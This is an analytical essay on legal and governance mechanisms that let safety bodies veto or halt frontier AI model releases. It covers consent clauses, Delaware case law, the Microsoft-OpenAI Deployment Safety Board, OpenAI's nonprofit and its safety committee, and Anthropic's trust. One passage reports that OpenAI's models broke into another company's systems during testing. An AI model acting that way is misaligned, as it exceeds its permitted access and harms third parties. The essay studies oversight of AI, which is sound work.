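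| Meaning of "release" | Release includes publishing the weights, giving access to anyone outside the company except its evaluators, and general use by staff. | Managers could call a launch a "preview" or a "pilot". |
| Evidence | An outside evaluator, whom the safety directors choose, tests the final version and sends them the full report. | The safety directors would have to rely on the managers' summary, or on tests of an earlier version. |
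| Deadline | The board votes within 20 working days after the safety directors receive the report. | Managers could demand an answer overnight, or a safety director could stall for months without giving a reason. |
| Default | If no safety director has voted for the release by the deadline, the company may not release the model. | Managers could argue that silence meant consent. |
| Quorum | A meeting on the release needs a safety director, and so does any adjourned meeting. | The others could not approve the release, but they could settle its terms and timing before a safety director had spoken. |
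| Emergency | The chief executive or any safety director may pause or withdraw a model at once. Managers may issue an urgent repair that lowers the risk of a model already in use, but must tell the safety directors within 24 hours. | A known flaw could stay open for a month, or managers could claim that competition made the launch itself an emergency. |

Suppose the evaluator puts a model at level 3, which requires the safety directors' consent, but the managers insist on level 2, which does not. A second expert could settle the disagreement within ten working days, and the model would stay unreleased until then. The expert would decide only the level, so the safety directors could still refuse consent if it were 3.

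After a refusal, the managers could add safeguards and resubmit the model. A new report would start a new 20-day period, and earlier refusals would not count against the safety directors. To discourage unexplained refusals, the clause could require the safety directors to explain in writing what evidence or changes might alter their decision. If both safety seats were empty, the safety stakeholder itself would decide.

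Twenty working days is about four weeks, a long time for a developer that releases a new model every two or three months. Managers could shorten the wait by giving the evaluator early versions, so only the last tests remained when training ended. Minor updates would need no new vote if the evaluator confirmed they were no riskier than the version the board had approved.

The draft still has a gap if a model passes as level 2, goes on sale, and turns out months later to be capable of level 3 harm. A veto over release would then come too late, and one safety director would have to use the emergency power against the wishes of the rest of the board. An extra sentence could require the company to suspend access within 48 hours of an evaluator's finding that a model had reached level 3, until a safety director agreed to restore it. That would work for a model on the company's own servers, but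 not for one whose weights were already public.

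## How joint venture consent rights are enforced

If managers ignore a clause like this one and release a model, the safety stakeholder has to find out, bring a claim and win an order before the release becomes irreversible. Joint venture partners go through the same steps when the other side ignores a consent right, but they usually have more time because a court can often unwind a contract or a share issue months later.

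### Finding out, and the right to sue

A partner typically learns of a breach from the accounts or from the directors and staff it has placed in the venture. This works fairly well for spending, which leaves invoices. A safety stakeholder with two part-time directors and no staff inside the company may not learn of a release until customers do. Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets directors inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their role, and the Court of Chancery hears disputes over access quickly, but a director must first suspect something to know which records to request.

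A joint venture partner can sue to enforce the agreement it signed, but a safety director often can't. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a seat on a company's board does not by itself entitle a director to sue on the company's behalf. The trust or nonprofit that appoints the director should therefore hold the right to sue. A state official may also be able to intervene, as California's attorney general might under that office's agreement with OpenAI, but will have other priorities.

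Many joint venture agreements send disputes to arbitration, in which the parties choose and pay private judges. Arbitration protects trade secrets, but a full case often takes two years. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator should normally issue a temporary order within 15 days of receiving the file. If the company disobeys the order, the holder of the consent right must go to court anyway. An arbitrator has no power over anyone who never agreed to arbitrate, such as a cloud provider that hosts the model.

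The Court of Chancery can issue a temporary restraining order within days and hold a full trial within months. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the judge scheduled the trial for October. A wait of that length could still be longer than the gap between two model releases.

### What a court can order

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys can be punished for contempt. To get one before trial in Delaware, the holder of a consent right must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm no later award could repair, and that refusing the injunction would do more harm than granting it.

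Irreparable harm can be hard to prove, and a federal judge refused Ben & Jerry's directors an injunction in 2022 because they had not shown it. In many contracts, both sides agree in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm, and Delaware judges usually accept such terms. In 2012 the Court of Chancery relied partly on one when it barred Martin Marietta, a maker of building materials, for four months from pursuing a hostile bid for its rival Vulcan because it had misused Vulcan's confidential information.

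The holder may also have to post security, which compensates the company if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. A developer that expected $300 million a month from a new model could ask for security on that scale, and few safety bodies could provide it. The agreement can set a nominal amount in advance, though a judge need not accept it.

| Remedy | Effect on an unauthorised merger | Effect on an unauthorised release |
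|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Stops the merger before it closes | Suspends access, but cannot recall published weights |
| Specific performance, an order to keep a promise | Makes the company hold the vote it promised | Makes the company run the tests it promised |
| Declaration of invalidity | Can undo the merger, unless innocent people would suffer too much | Cancels the board's approval, but the model may already be in use |
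| Damages | Compensate a shareholder for lost value | Pay a safety body almost nothing |

Damages are a poor remedy for breach of a safety consent right because they aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A safety trust has no lost profits to claim, as a commercial partner might, and the people whom a dangerous model might hurt are not parties to the contract. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but courts won't enforce one that is wildly out of proportion to the holder's likely loss.

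Judges have occasionally awarded the holder of a consent right the fee it might have charged for its consent. In the English case of *Wrotham Park* (1974), a developer built houses in breach of a restriction on the land. The judge refused to order their demolition and awarded £2,500, which was 5% of the developer's expected profit. Many AI companies would willingly pay 5% of their profit on a model to be rid of a veto. The UK Supreme Court has since narrowed when courts can make such awards.

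Damages make even less sense when the holder of a consent right owns part of the company. OpenAI's nonprofit owns 26% of the for-profit company, according to Zvi's newsletter *OpenAI #16*. If the nonprofit won $1 billion from the company, its stake would lose about $260 million in value.

### What the word "void" does

The drafters of an agreement can also decide what legal effect a breach will have. New York Business Divorce explains that under New York law, a transfer of an ownership stake in breach of an agreement may lead to damages but remains valid unless the agreement clearly makes such transfers void. In Delaware, whether the agreement specifies that a breach is "void" can decide a case, because the rights holder's delay or acceptance can save a voidable act but not a void one, as in the Moelis and Klaassen disputes. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) point out in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm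 Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* that later approval, known as ratification, can also save a voidable act but not a void one.

CompoSecure, which makes metal payment cards, hired CardUX to help sell them. It later argued in court that the contract was invalid because CompoSecure had failed to get approvals that its own LLC agreement required. The trial judge agreed that the company had skipped approvals for a deal with a related party, but found that it had ratified the contract by its later conduct.

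On appeal in 2018, the Delaware Supreme Court noticed that the judge had not ruled on another clause, which required approval from the board, the investors and, for a time, a majority of one class of members for certain spending above $500,000 in a year. Any action in breach of the clause would be "void and of no force or effect whatsoever" (Delaware Supreme Court, 2019). If the clause applied, no later conduct could have made the contract valid, so the court sent the case back. In *Report on Remand*, Laster (2019) found that the clause did not apply, because the contract did not require CompoSecure to spend more than $500,000 in any year. The Supreme Court upheld that finding, and CardUX kept its contract.

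CompoSecure argued that the contract was "void" for lack of approvals that CompoSecure itself had failed to seek. An AI developer that regretted an expensive computing contract could try the same thing by citing a safety consent it had never sought. To prevent this, a drafter could let only the safety stakeholder rely on the breach, though a court might then treat the contract as voidable rather than void. Computing contracts also often charge for actual use, so a veto modeled on the $500,000 threshold, which covers only contracts that "require" spending above a limit, could miss a very large training run.

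In *XRI v. Holifield*, Gregory Holifield transferred his stake in XRI, an LLC, to another company, Blue, to raise money. XRI's LLC agreement made such transfers void. But XRI's staff knew of his plans, helped him design ways to carry them out and said nothing about the transfer for years, according to Hogan Lovells' *XRI Investment Holdings v. Holifield*. The Court of Chancery found that this conduct would normally have defeated XRI's claim, but held that the word "void" ruled out that defence. It invited the Supreme Court to reconsider that rule.

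In September 2023, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the rule that members of an LLC may agree to "contractually specified incurable voidness", a phrase quoted in Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Clarifies Limits of Judicial Equitable Review of LLC Agreements* (2023). The court also reversed a ruling that had kept XRI from recovering damages and the legal expenses it had advanced to Holifield (Justia, *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings LLC*).

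This wording would protect a safety stakeholder that was slow to object, or whose own staff had gone along with a breach. It has much less effect on the release of a model. Sidley's *For Delaware LLCs, Contractual Freedom Overrides Equitable Defenses* (2023) explains that an incurably void transfer is treated as if it never happened. A judge can treat a share transfer that way because it exists only in law, but people who have downloaded a model still have it. The word "void" is more useful against a merger or an exclusive licence of the weights. The same wording also might not have the same force in an agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic, because both cases concerned LLCs, whose members have more freedom of contract than a corporation's stockholders.

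Delaware's statutes also let companies validate some void acts that ordinary ratification cannot. In 2020, corporations could do this under section 204 of the Delaware Code, but the LLC statute had no equivalent (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2020). The legislature added one in 2021. The people whose approval an act originally needed can now ratify it, and so can the people with power to amend the LLC agreement to allow it. If the other members can amend the agreement without the safety stakeholder, they can therefore ratify a breach of its veto. The agreement should require the stakeholder's written consent both for amendments and for ratification.

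Section 204 itself gives veto holders more protection. If the charter originally required particular directors to approve an act, ratifying it requires their approval too, provided that whoever nominated them still owns stock. In *Nguyen v. View* (2017), the founder of a company that makes adjustable window glass had withdrawn his consent to a funding round. The company went ahead anyway and raised about $500 million in that round and later ones. After an arbitrator found the first round invalid, the company tried to ratify it. The Court of Chancery held that section 204 could not be used to ratify a round he had deliberately refused to approve. The founder's veto survived, but enforcing it took years of litigation, and by then the company had already raised the money.

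### How freely the holder can refuse

Delaware law implies a duty of good faith into every contract, so a holder with broad discretion should not use it for purposes the parties plainly never intended. Many agreements go further and provide that a party may not "unreasonably withhold" consent. The English case of *Porton Capital v 3M* (2011) involved such a provision. 3M had bought a company that made a test for the superbug MRSA, and owed the sellers extra money if the test sold well. It needed their consent to close the business, which they could not unreasonably withhold. Sales were disappointing, the sellers refused consent, and 3M closed the business anyway.

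The High Court held that 3M had to prove the sellers' refusal was unreasonable and had failed to do so. The sellers could consider their own interests and did not have to weigh them against 3M's. But the business no longer existed, and the court awarded the sellers a small fraction of what they had claimed.

If a safety veto is subject to a reasonableness test, a judge may have to decide whether the evidence of danger was strong enough. A safety stakeholder would do better with a clause that lets it refuse consent whenever it honestly believes, after reading the test results, that a release is too risky. Managers could still challenge a refusal made for another reason, such as a dispute over grants.

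Directors nominated by a shareholder are in a harder position because they owe duties to the whole company. India's Supreme Court considered their vetoes in *Tata Consultancy Services v. Cyrus Investments* (2021). Charitable trusts own about 66% of Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata conglomerate. As long as the two main trusts together held at least 40%, the articles let them nominate a third of the board, and board decisions needed the affirmative vote of a majority of those nominees. The board dismissed its executive chairman, Cyrus Mistry, in October 2016. His family's companies, which held about 18% of Tata Sons, then claimed that the trusts had used their powers to oppress minority shareholders.

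An appeal tribunal ordered Mistry's reinstatement in 2019, but the Supreme Court reversed that order in March 2021. The court did not consider the affirmative votes oppressive in themselves. The trusts held two-thirds of the shares and could have elected the entire board, so the articles gave them less power than their shareholding allowed. The court also accepted that a director nominated by a charitable trust owes duties to the trust's beneficiaries as well as to the company.

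This is unusually direct support for a charity's veto, and a safety trust would want to cite it. But it carries limited weight outside India, and a trust with a handful of special shares could not argue that it had given up a majority owner's power. A safety director at a Delaware company would also be unwise to claim a second loyalty when acting on the board. The litigation took more than four years, during which Tata Sons operated under a new chairman.

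### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft shares with OpenAI is the closest thing in frontier AI to a joint venture consent right. In a submission to the British government, Microsoft (2023) said the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product. Their staff prepared files on each model's risks and test results. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then did its own safety review of each product. Neither company has published the board's rules, so outsiders can't tell whether its approval was a contractual condition or an internal procedure.

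In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, later said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. Some OpenAI staff believed the test used an unreleased version of GPT-4. By Kokotajlo's account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release. His claims appeared in a 2024 *New York Times* report that the NZ Herald republished.

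Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. He also said that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. This appears to conflict with Microsoft's statement that the joint board's processes began in 2021. OpenAI's spokesperson defended its safety record in general terms. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since confirmed that it did test GPT-4 on Bing in India. It also cites the *New Yorker*'s finding that OpenAI had advised against the test.

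According to the *New Yorker* account that Zvi quotes, OpenAI's own directors found out about "the breach" in India by accident, when an employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside at the end of a board meeting and asked whether she knew about it. Altman had not mentioned it during hours of briefings. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

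Another director, Helen Toner, found a related problem by asking for paperwork. Altman had told the board in late 2022 that the joint committee had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. Requesting documents costs far less than a lawsuit, and any safety director could ask for the signed approval before each release.

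Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023, and its erratic behaviour soon made front-page news. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the same chatbot months earlier, so some evidence of the test was public before the launch. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to remove Altman briefly as chief executive that November. Microsoft, which ran the test, faced no known consequences, and no public account mentions a lawsuit, a penalty or a suspension. OpenAI would have had to enforce the rule against its main investor, which also supplied its servers.

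Microsoft acted faster when its own staff committed the breach. In April 2024, its researchers in Beijing published a model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it within hours after realising that they had missed the required safety testing. Slashdot reported that company policy required approval from the Deployment Safety Board before publication. An employer can order its staff to take a model down without going to court. But people had already copied the model, and they posted it elsewhere.

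### An expert panel to decide when AGI arrives

Microsoft and OpenAI also had to agree on who would decide when a contractual threshold had been crossed. From 2019, their partnership treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a cut-off for Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its board was to decide when the company had built it. The board would therefore have been deciding a question worth billions of dollars to its own company. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied that decision to about $100 billion in profits (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

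In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Such a panel can stop either company from deciding in its own favour, but the agreement also took the final decision away from OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put the mission first.

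The panel seems to have lost its purpose within six months. Under new terms announced on April 27, 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of technological progress, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Two companies that create an expert panel by contract can usually agree to abolish it, so a safety stakeholder that relies on such a panel needs a veto over changes to that contract.

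A safety stakeholder also needs to read the final draft of the deal. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had a top condition for the original Microsoft deal, which was that it preserve OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-minded rival close to AGI. According to the account Zvi quotes, Amodei found a new term as the deal was closing that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. Altman at first denied that the term existed, and he does not remember the exchange.

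### What to arrange before a breach

A safety stakeholder that first learns of a release on launch day has little chance of getting a court order in time to stop it. The charter could require managers to give it ten working days' written notice of every release, with a signed statement of the model's risk level and any approval obtained. Managers who ignored this rule would be in breach whether or not the model was dangerous, which would make a quick court order much easier to get. A false statement would also expose the person who signed it to liability.

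Ten working days is enough for a prepared stakeholder to go to court. Its lawyers could file on the second day, ask for a temporary restraining order on the third and still have a week left. A stakeholder that first had to find a law firm, check for conflicts of interest and raise money could easily use up the whole period. The company should therefore pay in advance into a legal fund that the stakeholder controls, and the stakeholder should choose its own lawyers. If the company only advances expenses, the stakeholder may have to repay them, as happened to Holifield.

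OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board that can halt model releases, may lack much of the support and information it needs to enforce its approval right. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the company's restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff. It called on OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer and how the committee learns of safety incidents. The approval right also depends on contract terms that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders cannot judge how a court would enforce it.

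Some joint ventures enforce consent rights in advance by telling their bank to reject any large payment without a signature from each partner. An AI developer could similarly set up its release system so that a model above a stated risk level cannot go live without a safety director's electronic key. Engineers with enough access might bypass this control, but several people would probably have to cooperate, and the system's logs would record it. The company would also need a backup key-holder, because a lost key could delay an urgent repair.

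## What OpenAI's documents give its nonprofit and its safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares in OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation (PBC) that builds and sells the models. These shares let the nonprofit appoint the PBC's directors and veto six kinds of corporate decision. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also stop the release of a model. The share rights are in the PBC's public charter, but the committee's right to approve releases is in a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that OpenAI has not published.

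Most of what outsiders know about that contract comes from the two attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2025, California's Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the new PBC, and a memorandum with the nonprofit lists the terms he got in return. Delaware's Kathy Jennings obtained very similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

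### What the Class N shares control

The memorandum with the California Attorney General's office (2025) lists six steps that the PBC cannot take without the nonprofit's prior written approval. The list applies as long as the nonprofit holds Class N stock.

| Step that needs approval | What the wording covers or leaves out |
|---|---|
| Amending the PBC's corporate governance guidelines | OpenAI's safety policies are separate documents |
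| Amending Article III of the charter, which states the mission | Article III also contains the rule on how directors decide safety questions |
| Agreeing to or completing a "Deemed Liquidation Event", or selling material assets | The term usually means a merger or sale of the company; a licence of model weights might fall outside it |
| Issuing more Class N shares | No exceptions |
| Creating or issuing shares that vote on the election of directors | Exempts Class B shares issued for an acquisition, and the authorisation of more Class B shares |
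| Changing the charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately | Includes changes made "by way of merger or otherwise" |

The provision is carefully drafted and, like US Steel's charter, requires written consent and applies to mergers. But none of its six items covers a model release, a training run, the safety budget or the dismissal of a safety lead. For those, the nonprofit has to rely on the SSC and the directors it appoints.

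The nonprofit alone appoints PBC directors, but it shares the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points to a charter provision that lets a two-thirds vote of stockholders remove a director. Stockholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the PBC began, the nonprofit owned 26% and Microsoft roughly 27%. If the nonprofit voted against a removal, supporters would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, which would be impossible without Microsoft's.

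Not For Private Gain argues that this power weakens the nonprofit, because investors could use it against directors they think care too much about the mission. Fried and Reiter nevertheless class OpenAI's guardians as "fully insulated". The two views are compatible. Investors could use the power against a safety-minded PBC director, but they cannot dismiss the nonprofit's own directors, and the nonprofit chooses every replacement on the PBC's board.

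The nonprofit can also give all of this up, since under the memorandum its board decides whether to part with the Class N shares.

### From advice to a power to halt

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, in December 2023, a month after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman. Managers made release decisions, which the board could reverse. A release therefore went ahead unless the board found out about it and acted to stop it.

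OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024, and at first it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy experts. Altman was still a member when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board later that year.

The safety committee became more independent in September 2024. Altman left, Kolter became chair, and OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns had been addressed. The board set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent dated September 15, which OpenAI has not published.

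The 2025 memorandum refers back to that consent and adds that the SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do so even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They mostly changed the legal basis for those powers, from a board resolution that the directors could have quickly rewritten to a commitment to a state official.

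### A committee of one company with a say in another

The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board, and the PBC is a separate company. Such a committee has no authority over another company, even a subsidiary, unless a document grants it. The memorandum therefore required the two companies to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Because the nonprofit is a stockholder, the contract appears to fit section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, the 2024 provision on contractual vetoes.

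Keeping the committee in the nonprofit prevents the PBC's directors from dissolving it or replacing its members. The nonprofit's board may be able to do both. The memorandum requires the board to notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority, but not to get his agreement. For changes to the SSC's contract, the board only has to send him a copy promptly. The PBC's agreement to supply the nonprofit with staff and other resources cannot end without the nonprofit's written consent, but the memorandum sets no such condition for the SSC's contract.

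The meaning of an "effective" approval right is also unclear. The PBC might need the committee's approval before each release, or it might be free to proceed unless the committee halts the release. The memorandum contains language for both readings. It also says the right should match "current practice" before the restructuring, but this clarifies the right only if the reader knows what that practice was.

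The chair of the SSC cannot be a PBC director but can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He receives whatever information the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security. This is better than a typical investor's observer seat, which a company can suspend to protect trade secrets. However, he is entitled only to what the directors see, so if managers keep a bad test result from them, his observer role gives him no right to it.

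The PBC must also give the nonprofit free access to the research, models and employees that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This right is strong on paper, but a committee of part-time directors with no staff of its own would find it hard to know what to ask for.

### Directors who may consider only the mission

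The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* notes that an ordinary PBC's board decides how much weight to give profit and other interests. OpenAI's charter, however, says that on "safety and security issues" the PBC's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

Before the restructuring, OpenAI's for-profit arm had a duty to put the mission first in everything it did. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that directors of the planned public benefit corporation would lose that duty unless the company's charter restored it. The attorneys general got it restored only for safety and security issues. It doesn't cover lobbying, for example, unless lobbying counts as a safety issue.

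The mission-only rule restricts directors' reasons for a decision, but it doesn't give anyone the power to block that decision, as a veto would. Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion and would slightly help criminals break into computer networks. A director who votes for release because investors want the money breaks the rule, but one who does so because the money will pay for safety research, or because a more careless rival would otherwise take the lead, probably complies. Nobody else has to agree with that reasoning, and a court would have trouble establishing which reason was the real one.

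The rule may give more protection to directors who refuse. An investor who sued them over the lost $2 billion would have to explain why the directors should have considered money when the charter forbids it.

OpenAI also publishes the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the PBC's legal charter. In it, the company promises that if a safety-minded project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The attorneys general made the PBC adopt these principles. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

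### One release, followed through the documents

Suppose managers want to release a model that OpenAI's tests place just below a risk threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The table shows who could intervene after that.

| Who | How they would hear of it | Can they stop it? | On what ground |
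|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | From staff | Yes | Any |
| PBC board | From managers, if the matter reaches the board | Yes, by a majority | Only the mission, if it is a safety or security issue |
| SSC | Under the unpublished contract, and through the chair's access to board papers | Yes | Safety or security, even below the threshold |
| Nonprofit's board | From the SSC, or from directors who sit on both boards | Indirectly, by replacing PBC directors | The mission |
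| Attorneys general | No right to notice of a release | Only through a court | Breach of the commitments or of charity law |

If the SSC ordered a halt and the managers released the model anyway, the nonprofit would be the obvious plaintiff, since it signed the contract. The SSC might be able to start the case itself, or it might need a vote of the nonprofit's full board, depending on documents that outsiders have not seen. The nonprofit could also replace the PBC's directors, and the new ones could dismiss the chief executive. That might well be faster than a lawsuit, but it needs a majority of the nonprofit's board, and nearly all of its members would be voting on whether to remove themselves from the PBC's board.

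Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the parties are the California attorney general's office and the nonprofit. The PBC is not a party in its own name. If it ignored a halt, the attorney general's clearest case would therefore be against the nonprofit, for failing to keep the SSC's authority intact or to enforce it. According to Not For Private Gain, both attorneys general could also intervene if the SSC itself, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. They would be claiming that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties, and such a case could take far longer than a release.

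State law offers another way to enforce the SSC's power, though a narrow one. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, a developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In this example the model was below the threshold, so its release might not break the framework. The SSC's power is most useful when the company has followed its policy but the committee still thinks the model is unsafe, and in such cases SB 53 would probably not help enforce that power.

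### Twenty-one days to object

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, or an amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. The same notice is required before either headquarters moves out of California. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. A notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed, so it would not start the 21-day period.

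He cannot forbid any of these steps under the memorandum. If the 21 days pass and he still objects, he has to persuade a court that the nonprofit is breaking charity law or its commitments. The notice period gives him time to prepare that case before the deal closes, which matters because judges are reluctant to undo a finished merger. The memorandum has no expiry date, but the two parties can end it by written agreement, so its strength depends partly on who holds the office.

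The other conditions mostly concern openness and independence. The PBC must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. A majority of its directors must be independent, and the PBC's own board decides who qualifies. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them run banks that are OpenAI customers.

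### Nine directors on both boards

In *Our structure*, OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards, saying it is meant to "avoid fragmented governance" and make the mission and commercial success advance together. It also says that the nonprofit can replace the PBC's directors at any time and that no other company in the industry has stronger mission-focused governance. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) added that control and a large shareholding would give the nonprofit the technology and money to spread the benefits of AI.

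Not For Private Gain accepts that the result is far better than OpenAI's first plan and calls the SSC's approval right the most important improvement. But it argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless". The shared directors must attend yearly training on their separate duties, but this seems a weak remedy, because a person who has approved a launch date as a PBC director is unlikely to see it very differently as a nonprofit director.

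The attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter sit on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. The OpenAI Foundation met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also joined the SSC and is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, his appointment leaves nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors on both boards.

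The SSC had four members in late 2025, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. If Christiano's arrival is the only change since then, the committee now has five. Committees normally decide by majority, so the three directors who sit on both boards could approve a release that Kolter and Christiano both opposed. A rule that approval needs the vote of at least one member who sits only on the nonprofit's board would prevent this. The committee may already have such a rule without outsiders knowing.

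Besides its shares, the nonprofit holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI presents the warrant as a way to tie the money available for charity to the PBC's growth. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it gives the nonprofit, and so the SSC, a reason to prefer speed. The concern is fair, although no director would personally receive the extra shares.

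The two sides can't settle how much power the SSC has without a definition of "safety and security", which OpenAI has not published. The term clearly covers model releases, but it is much less clear whether it covers a contract with the Pentagon, which Not For Private Gain asked about, or a decision to keep training a model after a security failure. The written consent refers to model "development and deployment", which suggests that the SSC's oversight begins before release. That matters because in the 2026 incident, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing. But releases are the only thing the memorandum explicitly says the SSC can halt.

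Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than critics think. Still, "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of the body whose committee can overrule the PBC on safety. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI should get no credit for the approval right until it publishes the contract.

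### A stock market listing

Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the PBC's charter as of September 2026. The contract remained unpublished, and OpenAI had not confirmed that it was still in force. No public sign of a change to the charter or the contract had appeared by early December.

OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not settled on a date (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). By late September it had put the listing off until 2027 at the earliest, and The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker wants to be the app store for AI* quotes Altman as not wanting "additional pressure right now".

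To sell new shares that vote on the election of directors in a listing, the PBC would need the nonprofit's written approval under the Class N rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish any such approval. The group also wants confirmation that the SSC's contract will survive the listing, which is a sensible request because the unpublished contract could contain a fall-away clause that ends the SSC's right on listing. Companies that list in the United States generally have to file their charter and most important contracts with the regulator, so a listing may also let the public read this contract for the first time.

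## What Anthropic's documents give its trust, and what other developers leave out

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a sale that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who at the company can say no when safety and profit conflict. Formally, a majority of the directors has that power. Anthropic's safety stakeholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects and removes that majority but has no general veto over model releases, mergers or changes of mission.

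### A trust that chooses directors

The LTBT is a purpose trust, a legal arrangement that serves a stated aim instead of named people. It has up to five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic picked the first trustees, including Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Since then, the trustees have chosen their successors after consulting the company. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic pays the trust a modest sum for expenses.

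Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance interests that include profit. The trust's purposes match those interests, so a trustee who put profit first could still be acting within them. A director of OpenAI's nonprofit who put profit first would be acting outside its purposes, because its only purpose is its mission.

The trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which pays no dividends and carries few voting rights except over the directors the trust elects to Anthropic's board. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter read in early 2026, the trust elected four of the board's seven directors. It could apparently remove them at any time without giving a reason, though the unpublished trust agreement might restrict this.

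The charter also protected the trust's majority. Anthropic needed the trust's consent to change the number of board seats or weaken the trust's right to elect directors. The company could add seats without consent only if the trust elected at least half of them. Two new seats, for example, would give the trust at least five of nine, so the other stockholders could not outnumber its directors by enlarging the board.

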